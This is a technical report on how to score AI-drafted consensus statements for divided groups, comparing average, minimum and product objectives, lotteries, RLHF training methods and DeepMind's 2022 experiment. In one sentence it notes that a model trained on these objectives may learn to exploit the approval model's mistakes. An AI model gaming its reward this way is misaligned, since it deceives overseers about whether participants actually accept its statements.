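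Looking a few tokens ahead did not prevent vagueness. The lookahead statement on democracy runs to three long sentences and concludes that the state of democracy is "complex and multifaceted". A qualification that makes a controversial claim acceptable may come ten or twenty words later, too far away for a search that looks only four tokens ahead. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a system for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, guards against vagueness by separating quality from support, so a popular statement such as "the wage should be fair" may still deserve a low score for quality. A developer could apply the same check to the few best statements from any search before the group sees them.

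### Lotteries and the ex-ante core

Sometimes there is no compromise. Suppose two participants want statement X, a third wants statement Y, and each values their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. Either statement leaves someone with 0, so the product is zero for both and gives no basis for choosing between them. But if the group draws X with probability $x$ and Y otherwise, the first two participants each have an expected value of $x$ and the third has $1-x$.

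| Objective | What it maximises | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $(1+x)/3$ | 1 |
| Product | $x^2(1-x)$ | 2/3 |
| Minimum | the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$ | 1/2 |

The product gives each side a chance in proportion to its size. Blair and Larson choose it because the resulting lottery is always in the ex-ante core, which means that no coalition has a reason to break away before the draw. To test for this, they imagine that a coalition could take its share of the probability and use it as it likes. A coalition $S$ of $|S|$ participants out of $n$ blocks a lottery $q$ if there is another lottery $q'$ for which

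$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(q') \ge U_i(q)$$

for every member $i$, with a strict inequality for at least one. Here $U_i$ is the participant's expected value.

In the example, the third participant could take a third of the probability and assign it all to Y, for an expected value of 1/3. Maximizing the average gives this person 0, so they would block that outcome. The other two could take two-thirds of the probability and assign it to X, for an expected value of 2/3 each. Maximizing the minimum gives them only 1/2 each, so they would block that outcome. Maximizing the product gives everyone exactly what they could secure for themselves, and no other value of $x$ does so for both sides.

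The general proof is short. Let $q^*$ be the lottery with the highest product of expected values, which is also the one with the highest sum of their logarithms. Moving a little probability from $q^*$ to any other lottery $q'$ cannot raise that sum, and working out the rate of change gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i(q')}{U_i(q^*)} \le n.$$

If a coalition $S$ could block $q^*$, each of its $|S|$ members would have a ratio of at least $n/|S|$, and at least one would have more. Their ratios alone would add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

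The best lottery can differ from the best single statement even when a reasonable compromise exists. For the earlier statements A, B and C, A alone maximizes the average and B alone maximizes the minimum, whether or not lotteries are allowed. C has the highest product among single statements, but the lottery with the highest product gives A a probability of about 41% and C about 59%. This lottery lowers the fifth participant's expected approval from 0.45 under C to 0.35, but the other four gain enough from the chance of getting A that the product still increases.

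Blair and Larson first find the best lottery over all complete statements in a tree of possible continuations. They then generate the text by sampling each token with the probability that the lottery gives to the statements that continue that way. In a simulated test with 81 possible statements, no coalition could block the result at any level of polarisation, but the statement with the highest total became much easier to block as participants' preferences grew stronger.

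A tree of realistic length is too large to list, so one proposal is to choose whole blocks of tokens from a limited menu. The guarantee then covers only the statements that the menu allows. If two participants would each value one statement at 0.9, but the menu allows only another that they each value at 0.1, the product falls from 0.81 to 0.01 even though the lottery is still in the core. Reranking has the same weakness. A simpler option is to calculate the lottery directly from the predicted approvals of 16 drafts.

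Using predicted approvals also avoids a problem with the probabilities of long texts. Suppose each of five participants has a favourite statement that is worth nothing to the others, and there is one compromise. Maximising the product selects the compromise only if everyone values it at a fifth or more of their favourite. If value is measured by text probability and each token of the compromise is 10% less likely than the corresponding token of a favourite, the whole text is nearly 200 times less likely after 50 tokens. The resulting lottery would then draw one of the five favourites at random and never the compromise.

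### Whether a lottery can be a consensus

Blair and Larson suggest that everyone has "implicitly agreed" to a lottery in the core, because no coalition could do better with its share of the probability. This agreement is hypothetical, since no participant owns a share to withdraw. It also concerns the chances before the draw, whereas the group ends up with one particular text.

Adopting X outright would misrepresent one person. A lottery between X and Y misrepresents one person two-thirds of the time and two people the rest of the time, an average of 1.33 people. A fair draw does not make a statement that begins "We believe" any truer, and the group would do better to report the split.

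A lottery makes more sense for deciding whose turn it is than for deciding what everyone thinks. A group could use one to choose which draft to discuss first. If the same three people faced 30 questions and always split in the same way, a lottery would select the third participant's statement about ten times, whereas maximizing the average would never select it. This shares influence fairly, as long as nobody presents the 30 statements as the shared view of all three. Blair and Larson recommend that groups treat the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision, until people understand these methods better.

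## Training a model on each objective

Reranking and search leave the drafting model unchanged. A developer can also train that model on the objective, so that its drafts tend to be better compromises. This could help most where reranking fails, for example when a lone dissenter would accept only one draft in a hundred. But comparing objectives this way takes a lot of computation, because each one requires training a separate model.

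The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes texts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Under any of the three objectives, the model may learn to exploit the approval model's mistakes. DeepMind avoided this in 2022 by fine-tuning on quality ratings and using the objective only for reranking.

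The studies below trained assistants or decision policies for groups of users, or models that predict survey answers. None trained a model to write consensus statements, so their results apply only indirectly.

### Minimum of averages or average of minimums

Training covers many questions, so the developer has to combine scores across questions as well as participants, and the order can change the result. Suppose a model's statements get approvals of 0.9 and 0.1 from two participants on one question and 0.1 and 0.9 on the next. If the developer first averages each participant's approvals across questions, both averages are 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. If the developer first takes the minimum on each question, both minimums are 0.1, so the average is 0.1.

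Suppose a second model always writes compromises with a predicted approval of 0.45 from each participant. It scores 0.45 whether the average or the minimum is taken first. It therefore scores lower than the one-sided model on the minimum of averages, but higher on the average of minimums.

| Objective | Order | One-sided model | Compromising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Either | **0.50** | 0.45 |
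| Product | Average each participant first | **0.25** | 0.20 |
| Product | Score each statement first | 0.09 | **0.20** |
| Minimum | Average each participant first | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| Minimum | Score each statement first | 0.10 | **0.45** |

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when to average outcomes before scoring them and when to score each outcome first. Averaging first suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about typical speed and power use. Scoring first suits a patient who will have a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. The two orders are guaranteed to agree only when the objective is a weighted sum.

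Averaging each user's rewards before applying the objective can make a policy look fair when every outcome is unfair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a policy that tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets a reward of 1 and which gets 0. Each user's average reward is 0.5, but the product of their rewards is zero after every toss. If we measure the product by its geometric mean, all three objectives are concave, so a model's score is never lower when we average the rewards first than when we score each statement and then average the scores.

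Scoring each statement first is better for consensus statements. If the group changes with every question, a participant who loses on one question has no later ones on which to make up for it. DeepMind's groups stayed together for only four questions. Even in a permanent group, a statement that begins "We believe" and misrepresents one member is still inaccurate if the next statement suits that member. A standing committee might also want to ensure that the same person doesn't lose every time. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can raise several such concerns at once, and that existing methods handle only one at a time.

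Most of the published methods calculate each group's expected reward over all prompts and then apply the objective. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) all do this. The exception is *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), which combines the groups' scores separately for each question.

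The order of averaging and taking the minimum matters even with one question, because a model samples its drafts at random. If a developer averages each participant's approval over all the model's possible drafts and then takes the minimum, the model can score well by favouring each side half the time. Taking the minimum for each draft separately removes that incentive.

Fan and colleagues prove that scoring first can be much harder when a policy makes a sequence of decisions that each add to somebody's total. Even approximating the highest product is then intractable in general, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods among people as a special case. A consensus statement avoids this difficulty because each participant approves or disapproves of the finished text as a whole, so the developer can calculate the objective once per draft and use the result as an ordinary reward.

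Training on the product also requires a choice between the product itself and its logarithm. Both always select the same draft in reranking, but they can favour different models in training. If one model's statements have products of 0.5 and 0.01 on two questions and another's have 0.2 on both, the first model has the higher average product (0.255 against 0.2). The second has the higher average logarithm, because 0.2 × 0.2 is eight times 0.5 × 0.01. The logarithm better fits the reason for choosing the product, because it prevents success on easy questions from making up for near-rejection on hard ones.

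### Whose approval the training follows

Let $V_i$ be participant $i$'s average predicted approval of the model's statements, and $\theta$ the model's weights. When the developer averages first, the direction in which training adjusts the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla_\theta V_i .$$

Each $\nabla_\theta V_i$ is the adjustment that would raise participant $i$'s approval fastest, and the factor in front of it determines how much that participant counts. The factor is $1/n$ for everyone under the average and $1/V_i$ under the logarithm of the product. Under the minimum, it is 1 for the lowest scorer and 0 for everyone else.

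Scoring each statement first gives the same weights, except that they depend on the approvals of the particular draft. For other levels of inequality aversion $\alpha$, the weights follow the rate of exchange between participants and are proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. The table shows how much influence the fifth participant has when the model writes statement A, which has approvals of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20. The last column gives the effective number of participants, $1/\sum w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ are scaled to add up to 1.

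| Objective | Fifth participant's share of the weight | Effective number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20% | 5 |
| Product | 54% | 2.9 |
| α = 2 | 84% | 1.4 |
| Minimum | 100% | 1 |

The effective number gives a rough estimate of how much data each objective needs. If prediction errors are independent and equally large, training on the minimum takes about five times as many scored drafts as training on the average to get an equally steady signal, and training on the product takes about 1.7 times as many.

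Training on the product can become unstable when a participant's predicted approval is close to zero. At a predicted approval of 0.20, an error of 0.10 in either direction changes the participant's weight from 5 to 3.3 or 10. At 0.01, the weight is 100, and one prediction can dominate a batch of drafts. A lower limit of 0.02 on the predictions caps the weight at 50.

The minimum causes a different problem, because its weight jumps from one participant to another. Suppose two groups' averages are 0.60 and 0.58, and each training step raises the lower one by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.04. After one step they are at 0.56 and 0.63, so the next step favours the first group, and the model swings back and forth. Smaller steps reduce the swings. A high but finite inequality aversion also helps, because the weight then shifts gradually.

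As in reranking, a participant who dislikes every draft equally has no effect under the average or the product but makes the drafts tie under the minimum. Any differences in the lowest score then come from errors in predicting that person's approval. Some training methods rescale the scores for each question to a standard spread, which would make these errors influence the model as much as real differences in approval do. A developer who trains on the minimum should therefore leave out questions on which the lowest scores barely differ.

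Rescaling is useful for comparing objectives. In the example, the weights add up to 1 under the average and about 9.3 under the logarithm of the product, so the same drift penalty would restrain the first model much more than the second. Unless the developer adjusts for this, a difference between the trained models may reflect how far each moved from the original rather than its objective.

### Learning from several parties

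Any objective that protects the worst-off requires data that show who prefers what. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a population in which half the people value options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the three options look equally good. With a separate reward for each half, the product and the minimum both select B. The average is ½ for every option, so maximizing it doesn't favor B even with perfect information.

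Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this if each person supplies only one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), such data can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. DeepMind's data are better here because each participant rated six statements and the approval model takes that participant's opinion as input.

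Zhong and colleagues analyse how much data each objective needs. They assume that every comparison comes from a known party, either a person or a stakeholder group, whose preferences persist across prompts. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the response, but the parties differ along only $r$ shared dimensions, so data from one party help estimate the others' rewards. Their $\alpha$ is the exponent of the power mean, which is $1-\alpha$ in this report's notation.

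Their method is deliberately pessimistic. It works out which rewards are compatible with the data and judges each policy by the least favourable of them, so a policy can't win because of an optimistic guess about a party with few comparisons. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

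$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $C^*$ is larger when the data say little about the responses that the best policy would give. The bound has this form under all three objectives. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each party.

Under the bound, the minimum needs no more data than the average, even though few participants influence each of its training steps. This is because the bound describes the worst case, in which errors affect both objectives equally. It does not account for errors cancelling out, which favours the average. $C^*$ may also differ between objectives, since it depends on which policy is best.

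For the product, the constant in front of the bound reflects a trade-off in choosing $C_0$, the fixed number that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward to keep it positive. As in reranking, the size of this number can change the result. If rewards run from $-b$ to $b$ before the addition, one party's weight can be at most $(C_0+b)/(C_0-b)$ times another's. This factor is 21 when $C_0$ is $1.1b$ and 3 when $C_0$ is $2b$. It also limits how much the product can magnify errors in the estimated rewards, so a larger $C_0$ makes the product easier to learn but less protective of the worst-off.

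Zhong and colleagues trained policies on the product in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. Their method came closer to the highest possible product than learning each party's reward separately, and much closer than fitting one reward to everyone. Its policy also beat the single-reward policy on the average and the minimum. They did not train policies on the average or the minimum, so the simulation supports keeping the parties' data separate but doesn't help choose between the objectives.

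### MaxMin-RLHF and small minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the minimum as an objective for training language models in 2024. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts people into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group. At every step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model for that group alone.

They tested it on Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to play users with conflicting tastes. For comparison, they also trained models on a single reward fitted to both groups together, with either equal numbers from groups A and B or ten times as many from A. For each group, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, playing that group's users, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

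| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward, equal numbers | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward, ten A to one B | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one model, MaxMin-RLHF raised group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points and group A's slightly. But balancing the numbers alone produced about half of group B's gain in the first pair and 70 to 80% of it in the others. The remaining differences of 2 to 8 points are hard to interpret because, with only 50 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points.

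The experiment also leaves out the most informative comparison, training on the average of the separate group rewards, so the gain could have come from having a reward model for each group rather than from maximising the minimum. At a ratio of ten to one, the single reward model correctly predicted the preferences of group B, the minority, only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Maximising the minimum helps a small group only if the reward model for that group is accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority badly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. They propose reward models that share a layer trained on data from all groups, with a small separate part for each group. Both methods maximise the minimum during training. The table shows the minority's average score in two simulated tasks, film reviews and school maths.

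| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate | Reviews: shared | Maths: separate | Maths: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. For reviews, even the shared version scored well below the 0.81 reached by a model trained on the true rewards.

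Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group. They measure the gap between that group and the next by how spread out each group's preferred responses are. When the gap is large enough, the number of comparisons grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 16. This is consistent with the bound that Zhong and colleagues prove, because it takes a lot of data to tell which of two nearly tied groups is worse off, but mistaking one for the other does little harm.

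DeepMind's approval model uses one network to read everybody's opinions, so what it learns from some people informs its predictions for others. It can still be inaccurate for people whose kind of opinion was rare in the training data. When the drafting model is trained to maximize the minimum predicted approval, the predictions for those people may determine much of what it learns.

### Minimum, maximum, average and adaptive weights

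Srewa and colleagues compared several rules in the same training system. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Each country counted as one group. The system was federated, meaning each country's data stayed on its own computer, which sent only scores to the central server. The model predicted how people would answer each question, and each country's score depended on how well the prediction matched its own answers.

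The server combined the scores for each question by taking their minimum, maximum or average, or by an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low past scores. The product was not an option. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers from most to least popular, and its score depended on how many it put in the right place. The table shows the results of training on that score.

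| Rule | Mean score | Worst country's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | **0.61** | 0.45 | **0.95** |
| Average | 0.58 | **0.47** | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest worst-country score of the four rules, and training on the average gave the highest. This may be partly because the minimum for each question can come from a different country, while the evaluation uses the country that does worst overall. The differences are small and the results have no error margins, but they provide no evidence that training on the minimum protected the worst-served country.

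Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule. Their discussion gives its worst-country score as 0.61, but in their results table 0.61 is the mean and 0.45 is the worst. The rule's higher fairness index shows only that countries' scores were more alike, because the index is 1 whenever all the scores are equal, even if they are low.

The adaptive rule switches to the plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9. In a second task, where the model predicted the percentage choosing each answer, the index was close to 0.99 for some of the rewards, and the adaptive rule and the average gave nearly identical results. When the index is lower, the adaptive weights are small enough that the formula works almost like a weighted average. A country whose past score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The extra weight protects groups that repeatedly score low, but it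 can't protect a participant who takes part in only one discussion and has no past score.

### Whose feedback to collect

An objective can also affect training by guiding the choice of data. Ding and colleagues used one to decide whose preferences people should label when AI predictions must supply the rest. Their rule ranks each possible label by the product of three numbers: how much the label should improve the data, how much priority the person whose preference it records has, and a weight that is larger for people whom the data represent poorly.

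Changing the inequality aversion $\alpha$ had little effect. When everyone had equal priority, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 6 improved the data for the worst-represented tenth of people by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. After training, four combinations of priority and inequality aversion gave results within 0.13 points of each other. Choosing labels by this rule instead of at random or by the model's uncertainty changed the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

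The effect of $\alpha$ is small partly because of the scale. In one dataset, the average starting score was 0.82 overall and 0.77 for the worst-represented tenth. Because Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to each score, someone in that tenth gets only about 25% more weight than the average person even at $\alpha = 6$. Predicted approvals of a divisive statement can differ far more than these scores do, and the choice of objective would then matter more. Still, a developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from finding the people whose approval the model predicts badly than from adjusting $\alpha$.

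### Applying this to consensus statements

An assistant can answer different users differently. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user with opposite preferences between two responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed choice or lottery between the responses yields an average value of 0.5, while an assistant that recognises the types can give every user the response they prefer, for an average of 1. Training a consensus system can't remove the conflict in this way, because a group statement has to be the same for all members.

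The win rates and survey scores don't apply to consensus statements either, because they measure how well a model serves separate users rather than whether people accept a shared text. The training weights do apply, and so does the need for accurate predictions for people with unusual opinions. Training could also produce more vague statements than reranking. If the approval model overrates bland statements for dissenters, reranking can select one only when it is among the candidates, whereas a model trained to maximize the minimum can learn to write one every time.

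To find out with little effort whether training is likely to be worthwhile, a developer can sample a few hundred drafts for some difficult questions and ask dissenters to rate those with the highest predicted minimum approval. If the dissenters find some of them acceptable, sampling more drafts or improving the approval model may be enough. If they find none acceptable, training is worth considering, with the objective applied to each statement separately. The logarithm of the product, with a lower limit on the predictions, is a reasonable first choice because it favours the dissenter while still counting the other four participants' approval.

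## Testing whether the objective changed what participants got

In 2022, DeepMind tested whether the choice of objective makes any difference to real groups, which is useful to know before training a model on an objective or choosing one for reranking. The statements chosen under the average, the minimum and the product did not differ in the way one would expect from the objectives.

### The 2022 comparison

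*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* describes the experiment in an appendix. The team generated candidate statements with its main drafting model, reranked them under each of the three objectives, and asked participants to rate their agreement with the top-ranked statement from each. It then scored each group's actual ratings by their average, minimum and product. If reranking works as intended, the utilitarian winner should have the highest average rating, the egalitarian winner the highest minimum and the Nash winner the highest product.

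A round from the paper's main evaluation, on whether to ban smoking in the home, shows how the scoring works. Its four statements come from four writing methods, not from the three objectives. Ratings use the seven-point scale, where 3 is "somewhat disagree" and 5 is "somewhat agree".

| How the statement was produced | Ratings | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, reranked by average | 5, 7, 3, 7 | **5.5** | **3** | **735** |
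| Fine-tuned model, no reranking | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 192 |
| Prompted model, with examples | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 108 |
| Prompted model, no examples | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 81 |

The reranked statement would ban smoking in public places but not at home. It has the highest average and product, but it ties with the last statement on the minimum. Bakker and colleagues left ties out of their win rates. Minimums tie more easily than averages on a seven-point scale, so a comparison of minimums probably uses fewer rounds.

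Comparing three pairs of objectives on three measures gives nine win rates. No objective had the expected advantage on its own measure. Eight of the nine 95% intervals included 50%, the result expected by chance. The ninth excluded 50%, but in the opposite direction to the one expected, because the utilitarian statements had higher minimum ratings than the egalitarian ones.

That reversal may be due to chance. If the nine comparisons were independent, at least one 95% interval would be misleading 37% of the time, but they are related, so the true figure is probably lower. In the main text, Bakker and colleagues report no reliable differences in the average or minimum rating, and say they cannot conclude from these results alone that different objectives lead to different behaviour. The appendix shows the nine win rates only in a chart and does not state how many people or groups took part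 or how many rounds ended in ties.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human raters since. Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine against human mediators and against versions of itself with parts removed. Blair and Larson did not ask participants to rate the statements from their egalitarian search.

### What reranking by the average achieved

Reranking itself worked, which makes the null result more surprising. In the main evaluation, 530 people in groups of five discussed questions on topics the models had seen in training, and 267 people in groups of four discussed new topics. Each group rated two statements from each of four methods. Groups preferred the statements reranked by average predicted approval to those from the two prompted models more than 70% of the time. The reranked statements also beat every baseline on the group's minimum rating, which the average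 objective does not target.

The next table covers only divisive rounds, in which at least one person disagreed with the rest about the plain position everyone rated at the start.

| Method | Statements less divisive than the position | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, reranked by average | **65.6%** | **40.8%** |
| Fine-tuned, no reranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted, with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
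| Prompted, no examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The differences between the methods are more informative than the percentages. As printed, the two formulas for divisiveness use different scales. A three-to-two split scores 0.2 for a position but 0.6 for a statement. If the team compared these numbers directly, a statement could count as less divisive than the position even if nobody changed sides. The formula also drops neutral ratings, so four people who agree and one who is neutral may count as unanimous.

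Reranking produced a modest gain. Compared with the same model without reranking, it raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and 30% on new ones. According to the appendix, this effect is similar in size to the 70-billion-parameter system's advantage over a much smaller one, which it beat 59.4% of the time. Changing the objective used for reranking may well have a smaller effect than adding reranking did.

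### Why the objectives may have looked the same

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the average already does much of the minimum's work. The main results support this, since statements chosen for their average also raised the lowest ratings. A rough calculation shows how much overlap to expect. Suppose five participants' approvals of each draft vary independently around the same mean, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gap between the average and the minimum is then unrelated to the average, so the correlation between the two across drafts is simply the ratio of their spreads:

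$$\frac{0.45\sigma}{0.67\sigma} \approx 0.67.$$

With perfect predictions, choosing the draft with the highest minimum approval out of 16 raises the minimum by about 1.10σ over a random draft. Choosing the draft with the highest average raises the minimum by 0.79σ, or 72% as much, even though the average doesn't take into account who is worst off. If the drafts also differ in general quality, and this shared part of approval varies as much as each person's individual part, the correlation between a draft's average and its minimum rises to 0.91.

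The average and minimum are more strongly correlated in small groups. In a group of 50 whose members shared no view of which statements were better, the correlation would be only 0.30. The correlation also falls, to 0.45, if the same one of five people always has the lowest approval, and it can become negative if that person dislikes whatever the others like.

Many of DeepMind's rounds had no such dissenter. Everyone was on the same side of the initial position for about half the questions on familiar topics and 63% of those on new topics. The main evaluation reports results separately for divisive and undivisive questions, but the comparison of objectives does not. If the egalitarian statement had the higher minimum in 60% of divisive rounds and, by chance, in 50% of the rest, its overall win rate would be 55% with equal numbers of each. Detecting a 55% win rate takes four times as many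 comparisons as detecting a 60% one.

Overlap explains why the objectives might perform about equally well, but not why the utilitarian statements would have higher minimum ratings. If the predictions were accurate, the egalitarian statements should still have slightly higher minimum ratings.

Prediction error could explain it. Let $p_i$ be participant $i$'s predicted rating of a draft, and let the real rating be $p_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the part that the approval model cannot foresee. A slightly higher $p_i$ raises the group's real minimum only if participant $i$ turns out to be the lowest rater, so

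$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_j\,(p_j+e_j)\Bigr] = \Pr(i \text{ is the lowest rater}).$$

If the model can identify the lowest rater with certainty, that person's prediction should get a weight of 1 and everyone else's 0, so the egalitarian objective is correct. If the model's errors are similarly distributed for everyone and much larger than the differences between their predictions, each person is about equally likely to be the lowest rater, so every prediction should get the same weight, $1/n$, as under the average. With an approval model this weak, maximising the predicted average is therefore the best way to raise the real minimum.

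For example, suppose the model predicts a rating of 5 from all five participants for one draft, and ratings of 6, 6, 5.5, 5.5 and 4.5 for another. The egalitarian objective picks the first. If the model's prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point, the expected lowest rating is about 3.8 for the first draft and 4.1 for the second. The first draft is better for the worst-off participant only if the standard deviation is below about half a point.

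Real ratings may well be less predictable than that. In the smoking round, two participants strongly agreed with the reranked statement but somewhat disagreed with the one from the model prompted without examples, although both statements oppose a ban on smoking at home. Their written opinions suggested that they would agree with both.

Offsets between participants would also favour the utilitarian objective, since they can change the choice under the minimum but not under the average of raw scores. The Nash objective may have chosen statements using a different zero point from the one used to evaluate them. The product of the real ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, but predicted scores could fall below zero, and the paper does not explain how the team multiplied those.

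The drafts may have been too alike for the objective to matter. They came from one fine-tuned model, and Tessler and colleagues report no special mechanism for varying drafts even in the successor system, beyond preventing exact repeats. The 2022 appendix does not specify whether the three objectives were applied to the same batch of 16 drafts or to a separate batch each. If they shared a batch, they may often have selected the same draft. If they had separate batches, an unusually good draft in one batch could have hidden a small difference between the objectives.

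The evaluation may also have missed some dissenters. DeepMind again dropped inconsistent raters, which left 1,164 of 1,687 people (69%) in its evaluation data, so the reported minimum rating is the minimum among those who remained. If exclusion was unrelated to approval, the person with the lowest rating was missing about 31% of the time, and only about 16% of groups of five kept all their members.

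Finally, the comparison of objectives may have had too little data to detect a difference. The experiment on model size had 224 participants, and its 95% intervals for win rates near 50% or 60% extended about seven points either way. A comparison of objectives with the same precision would detect a true win rate of 55% less than a third of the time. This is only a guide, because the appendix does not say how large the actual comparison was.

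Reranking drafts by the approval model's predictions beat not reranking, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the predictions were useless. The published results cannot distinguish between the other explanations. Several may be true at once, and each needs its own measurement. DeepMind did not release the data, so outside researchers cannot check how often the objectives picked the same draft or whose ratings the model got wrong.

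| Possible explanation | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|
| The average already helps dissenters | Compare both objectives' lowest ratings with those for a random draft |
| The drafts are too similar | Ask some groups to rate every draft |
| The model cannot identify dissenters | Compare the predicted lowest rater with the real one |
| Offsets distort the comparison between people | Compare each person's mean prediction with their mean rating |
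| Most groups already agree | Report divisive questions separately |
| There are too few comparisons | Report the number of untied pairs and the intervals |

### A test that could detect a difference

A researcher could start without recruiting anybody, because the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments are public. Three of the main groups of participants alone completed 1,047 rounds, and in each round participants rated their agreement with several statements and ranked them. These ratings would show how often the highest average, minimum and product belong to different statements. The researcher could then use an approval model to predict the same ratings, and check whether the statement with the highest predicted average, minimum or product also did well on that measure in the real ratings. However, participants saw only statements that had already won a simulated vote,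 and these are probably more alike than a fresh set of drafts. It would therefore be informative if the objectives often picked different statements, but if they rarely did, that would not show that they also pick the same statement from a wider selection.

A new experiment should apply all three objectives to the same batch of drafts for each question and count how often they select different ones. This requires opinions and predictions but no ratings. The count also determines whether the rest of the experiment is affordable, since Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product gave different results in under 1% to 17% of cases, depending on the data.

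Participants should then rate drafts only for questions on which the two objectives choose different ones. When both objectives choose the same draft, its ratings cannot show which objective is better, and including those questions pulls the win rate towards 50%. But the results should also give the share of questions on which the objectives disagree. If the average and the minimum disagree on 15 questions in 100, and the draft chosen by the minimum has the higher lowest rating on 9 of them and the lower one on 6, switching from the average to the minimum helps the worst-off participant on a net 3 questions in 100.

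The test needs many participants if the objectives rarely select different drafts. Suppose they do so on 15% of questions, and a third of the rated pairs tie on the minimum rating. To get 194 untied pairs, the researcher needs about 1,940 questions. With five people per group and four questions each, that takes 485 groups, or 2,425 people. The whole 2022 study, including training, had 3,211. Choosing questions that divide people should make the selected drafts differ more often. So should asking the model for drafts that take different positions, although the result then applies only to systems that do the same.

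#### What to ask participants

Every member of the group should rate both statements in random order, without knowing which objective was used to select each one. They should also rate a random draft from the same batch. If both selected statements have higher minimum ratings than the random draft, by about the same amount, this supports Bakker and colleagues' explanation. If only the statement selected with the utilitarian objective has a higher minimum, the approval model probably cannot predict who will object.

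Having participants rate each statement twice, as DeepMind's did, helps to measure inconsistency. The researcher should keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without inconsistent raters separately. Excluding those raters could remove an undecided dissenter, whose rating may be the minimum that the experiment is meant to measure. Tessler and colleagues also found that a statement's length affected agreement ratings, so the analysis should check whether one objective gets higher ratings only because it selects longer statements.

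Some groups should rate all 16 drafts twice. DeepMind allowed about a minute per statement, so one pass would take about 16 minutes and two would take about 32. The first pass can identify the best draft under each objective, and the second can measure how good that draft is. Using the same ratings for both steps would exaggerate the benefit, because a draft can come first partly because a few ratings happened to be high. Suppose the draft with the highest minimum in the first pass has only a slightly higher minimum in the second pass than the draft with the highest average. Then better predictions would not help much, and the system needs more varied drafts. If its minimum is clearly higher but the approval model fails to pick it, the predictions need to improve.

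#### What to report

For every pair of objectives, the results should include the average, minimum and product of the ratings, and a low quantile, such as the second-lowest rating in groups of five. The researcher should decide before the experiment whether to number the ratings from 0 or 1, because this can change which statement has the higher product. The results should also include differences in rating points beside the win rates, since raising someone's rating from 2 to 3 or from 2 to 6 counts equally as one win.

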